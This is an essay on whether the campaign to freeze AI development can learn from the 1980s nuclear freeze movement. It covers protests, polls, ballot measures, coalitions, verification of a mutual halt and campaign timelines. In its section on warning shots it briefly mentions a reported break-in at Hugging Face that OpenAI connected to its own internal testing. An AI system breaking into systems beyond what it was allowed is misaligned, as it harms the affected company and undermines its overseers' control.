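On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at rural property, as a survivalist would. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing improvements in AI models, and Sam Altman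 of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with penalties modeled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI".

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited people to leave work or class on October 20. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched Irreplaceable in August. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), activists rallied across 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) counted dozens of participants at one state college. Even at 100 people per site, the total would have been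 about 5,000. In London that February, about 300 people had joined what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held about AI safety.

About one in every 120 to 240 freeze supporters attended the New York rally of June 1982. At the same rate, the 48 percent of American adults who favor a pause in AI development would produce a march of half a million to a million people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1982 rally took place on a Saturday and came more than two years after Forsberg published her proposal, while Irreplaceable was two months old. Some reluctance to protest may also be peculiar to the AI safety movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

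Voters did much more than protesters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, went against the industry in November. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Political groups that favor more regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. But a voter who rejects a data center may be thinking about her electricity bill rather than AI, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centers in a single question.

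### Should campaigners copy the freeze?

In *Freeze AI!*, an article in *The Nation*, Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that opponents of AI companies don't need to invent a new kind of movement. He credits the nuclear freeze campaign's success to ballot measures, an unlikely coalition, and a simple, ambitious demand that applied to both superpowers. The coalition included retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, unions, and people who wanted a balanced budget.

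The AI movement hasn't yet built such a coalition. Irreplaceable's listed partners for the walkout include National Nurses United, but also the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, which would put off many Trump voters. Conservatives who want rules for AI have their own organization, Humans First, whose platform is called "America First AI Policy" (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Progressive groups, meanwhile, have threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who won't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Both sides want stronger rules, but they don't yet have ballot wording that both would support.

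On November 30, Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development, using the nuclear freeze as its model. Noah Rothman responded the next day in *National Review*. His article, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), calls such opponents of AI development dogmatic and cites Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was strategically vacuous. A complete nuclear freeze would have kept vulnerable missiles in service, and a halt to all AI development might similarly keep today's flawed systems in use and delay better ones.

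Both men could be right, because this objection is about what a freeze would do and Lovely's argument is about how to build support for one. The nuclear freeze was very popular, but the House endorsed a vague version of it, and Congress approved money for the MX missile only weeks later. Irreplaceable leaves this out. It tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but more than five years passed between the rally and the INF Treaty.

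The writer Anton Leicht objects to a mass movement of any kind. In Transformer's article, he predicts that it would attract people with misguided proposals and "muddy the policy conversation". Supporters can reply that quiet work by experts has had fragile results. Experts helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, but the Trump administration revoked it.

### Harrison's estimates

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison (2023) compared technologies that governments or companies had restrained after protests. He estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of each outcome.

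| Outcome | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx test, meant to study dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a "nuclear freeze" | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
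| Stricter international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals | 1–10 |

For example, if the nuclear treaties had a 50 percent chance of happening with the protests, Harrison's figure implies a 35 to 45 percent chance without them.

These ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are personal judgments, not statistical estimates. He spent only a few hours on each case and says he may have overlooked important facts. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. He chose cases in which protests might have worked, so the list can't show how often protests succeed. Reagan softened his language but never moved toward the kind of freeze Forsberg meant.

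Still, Harrison sensibly gives protesters more credit for changing what one government or university did than for changing international agreements. The history of the freeze supports this, since the campaign's influence on Reagan's speeches is much easier to show than its influence on the INF Treaty. Stopping AI development everywhere would take an international agreement, so the lower rows of the table are the most relevant to campaigners with that goal.

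### No Hiroshima

Everyone who worried about nuclear war knew that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Harrison notes that AI has had no comparable "warning shot". Smaller incidents have frightened specialists. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported alarm inside and outside the AI laboratories after OpenAI connected a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own internal testing. But no incident has given the public a shared picture of how AI might kill people.

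Research on mental images is hard to apply to AI. Antinuclear activists could describe burned bodies and rubble, but people who fear AI disagree about what the catastrophe would look like. If a film showed one version, viewers might dismiss it as science fiction.

But Hiroshima did not keep people mobilized. In 1969, 24 years after the bombings, 2 percent of Americans named nuclear war as a leading problem. *The Day After* held people's attention for only a few weeks. An AI disaster would probably also bring only a burst of attention, so campaigners would need an organization and a demand ready before it faded. Public opposition may not require a catastrophe. Harrison points out that Europeans turned against genetically modified crops within a few years, though the crops had caused no disaster. Opponents talked mostly about injustice and attacked particular companies.

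### A product people use

A nuclear freeze would have taken nothing away from ordinary people, except those who worked in weapons plants. AI is different because people like using it. In the YouGov poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A pause on new models could leave the existing ones in use, which may be why the "good enough" wording drew so much support. But people would still give up later improvements, perhaps including new medicines.

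AI affects people's work, schooling and electricity bills, which also gives them more reasons to oppose it. Irreplaceable's home page lists three aims, "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the last is about extinction. The nuclear freeze campaign also attracted people with other grievances, including voters who wanted military money spent at home.

One finding from Europe applies especially well to AI. Protests against the Euromissiles were largest, relative to population, in countries whose governments had not yet decided whether to accept the weapons. A proposed data center also gives residents a local decision with a set date, and they have been winning these votes. But a company can build in the next county, and residents who object to noise or water use may be satisfied if the company reduces these problems, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

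### A mutual halt and how to check it

Forsberg's freeze applied to both superpowers, and most Americans rejected a freeze that bound only their own country. According to KQED, participants in the walkout demanded a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules, which leaves open what China would do. People who tell a pollster they want a pause may not want one that stops American companies while Chinese companies continue.

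Some supporters of a mutual halt think that inspectors could track AI chips much as they track the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on a scarce physical ingredient, so whoever controls the ingredient controls most of the risk. It also describes a proposal for letting rivals check what is happening inside a data center.

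NIPP (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. Countries compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. Unlike a missile, which has one use, the same chips might run a hospital's records and later train a dangerous model. Better methods also get more out of the same hardware. If researchers halved the number of chips a given model needs, a limit of 100,000 chips would allow what had previously taken 200,000.

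NIPP adds that China is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, so it gains if others slow down while it catches up. This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a mutual pause that inspectors could enforce, because that would preserve the American lead. In 1982 the Heritage Foundation opposed the nuclear freeze for the opposite reason, that it would lock in a Soviet advantage.

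A country in the lead might have another reason to refuse mutual monitoring. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that thinks it is about to gain such a monopoly has little reason to show a rival how close it is.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement because verification problems could defeat an AI treaty even if governments agreed on the rules. These problems can also lose a campaign votes before a treaty exists. In California, the nuclear freeze passed by only four points after opponents argued that nobody could check Soviet compliance. A mutual AI freeze will probably have broad appeal, but will likely lose some support when opponents ask how it would work.

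### Experts who disagree

In the 1980s, generals and peace activists agreed that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people but disagreed about how to prevent one. AI experts disagree even about whether AI poses any danger of extinction. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls extinction scenarios a distraction from real problems. In the Public First poll, only about half of respondents said that the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them. Some of the others may suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, since they make the product sound powerful.

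By 1984, some antinuclear audiences already knew the danger and wanted to know what to do. AI campaigners have a more divided audience. People who already believe the warnings probably need a remedy more than another frightening speech. Skeptics need to hear the argument for the danger first, because people who think a threat is trivial tend to ignore the remedy, as Americans did with radon. Physicians and bishops gave antinuclear warnings credibility with people who distrusted protesters. Researchers who give up well-paid jobs to speak out may do the same for AI warnings, though their resignations cannot settle the scientific dispute.

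### The time available

The INF Treaty came more than seven and a half years after Forsberg's proposal. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a much shorter schedule. The group wants to build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028, lobby a new president in 2029, and have binding federal rules by January 1, 2030.

Whether that is fast enough depends on whose forecast is right. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent over the decade from September 2026, and is the same every year, about a third of it would fall before the plan's deadline. Coxon's worst case was two years, so if he is right, the catastrophe could come before the 2028 election.

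A short deadline makes the danger feel close, which Diamond and Bachman thought would motivate people, but it makes a campaign less likely to finish in time. People may also leave once the deadline passes, as many Euromissile protesters did when the missiles arrived. Those who continued usually had another decision to influence or a local task. An AI campaign with no smaller goals may lose its members if a company announces superintelligence or if a predicted date passes uneventfully.

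### Who can say yes

Two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and their leaders could eventually sign a treaty. Several companies build the most advanced AI, and experts cited by Fortune say that none can credibly slow down alone, because a company that did would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. The companies therefore want a government-backed system that verifies a slowdown and holds everyone to the same rules. People at OpenAI may agree with a protester outside their office but say that the decision belongs to the US government.

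The companies' agreement could also weaken the movement. In 1982 a White House aide wanted to co-opt part of the freeze campaign by using the word "freeze" for Reagan's own policy, and moderates drifted away once the administration promised serious talks. Amodei and Altman may be sincere about slowing down, but campaigners still have reason to ask for commitments that outsiders can check, because a promise to go more slowly is even vaguer than the resolution the House passed in 1983.

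An agreement with China on AI would need the American president's support, and Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax. He could still change his position. Reagan signed the INF Treaty five years after accusing foreign agents of helping to start the freeze movement. But Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945, so the public was pushing him toward something he already favored, whereas Trump has said that his concern is losing the AI race.
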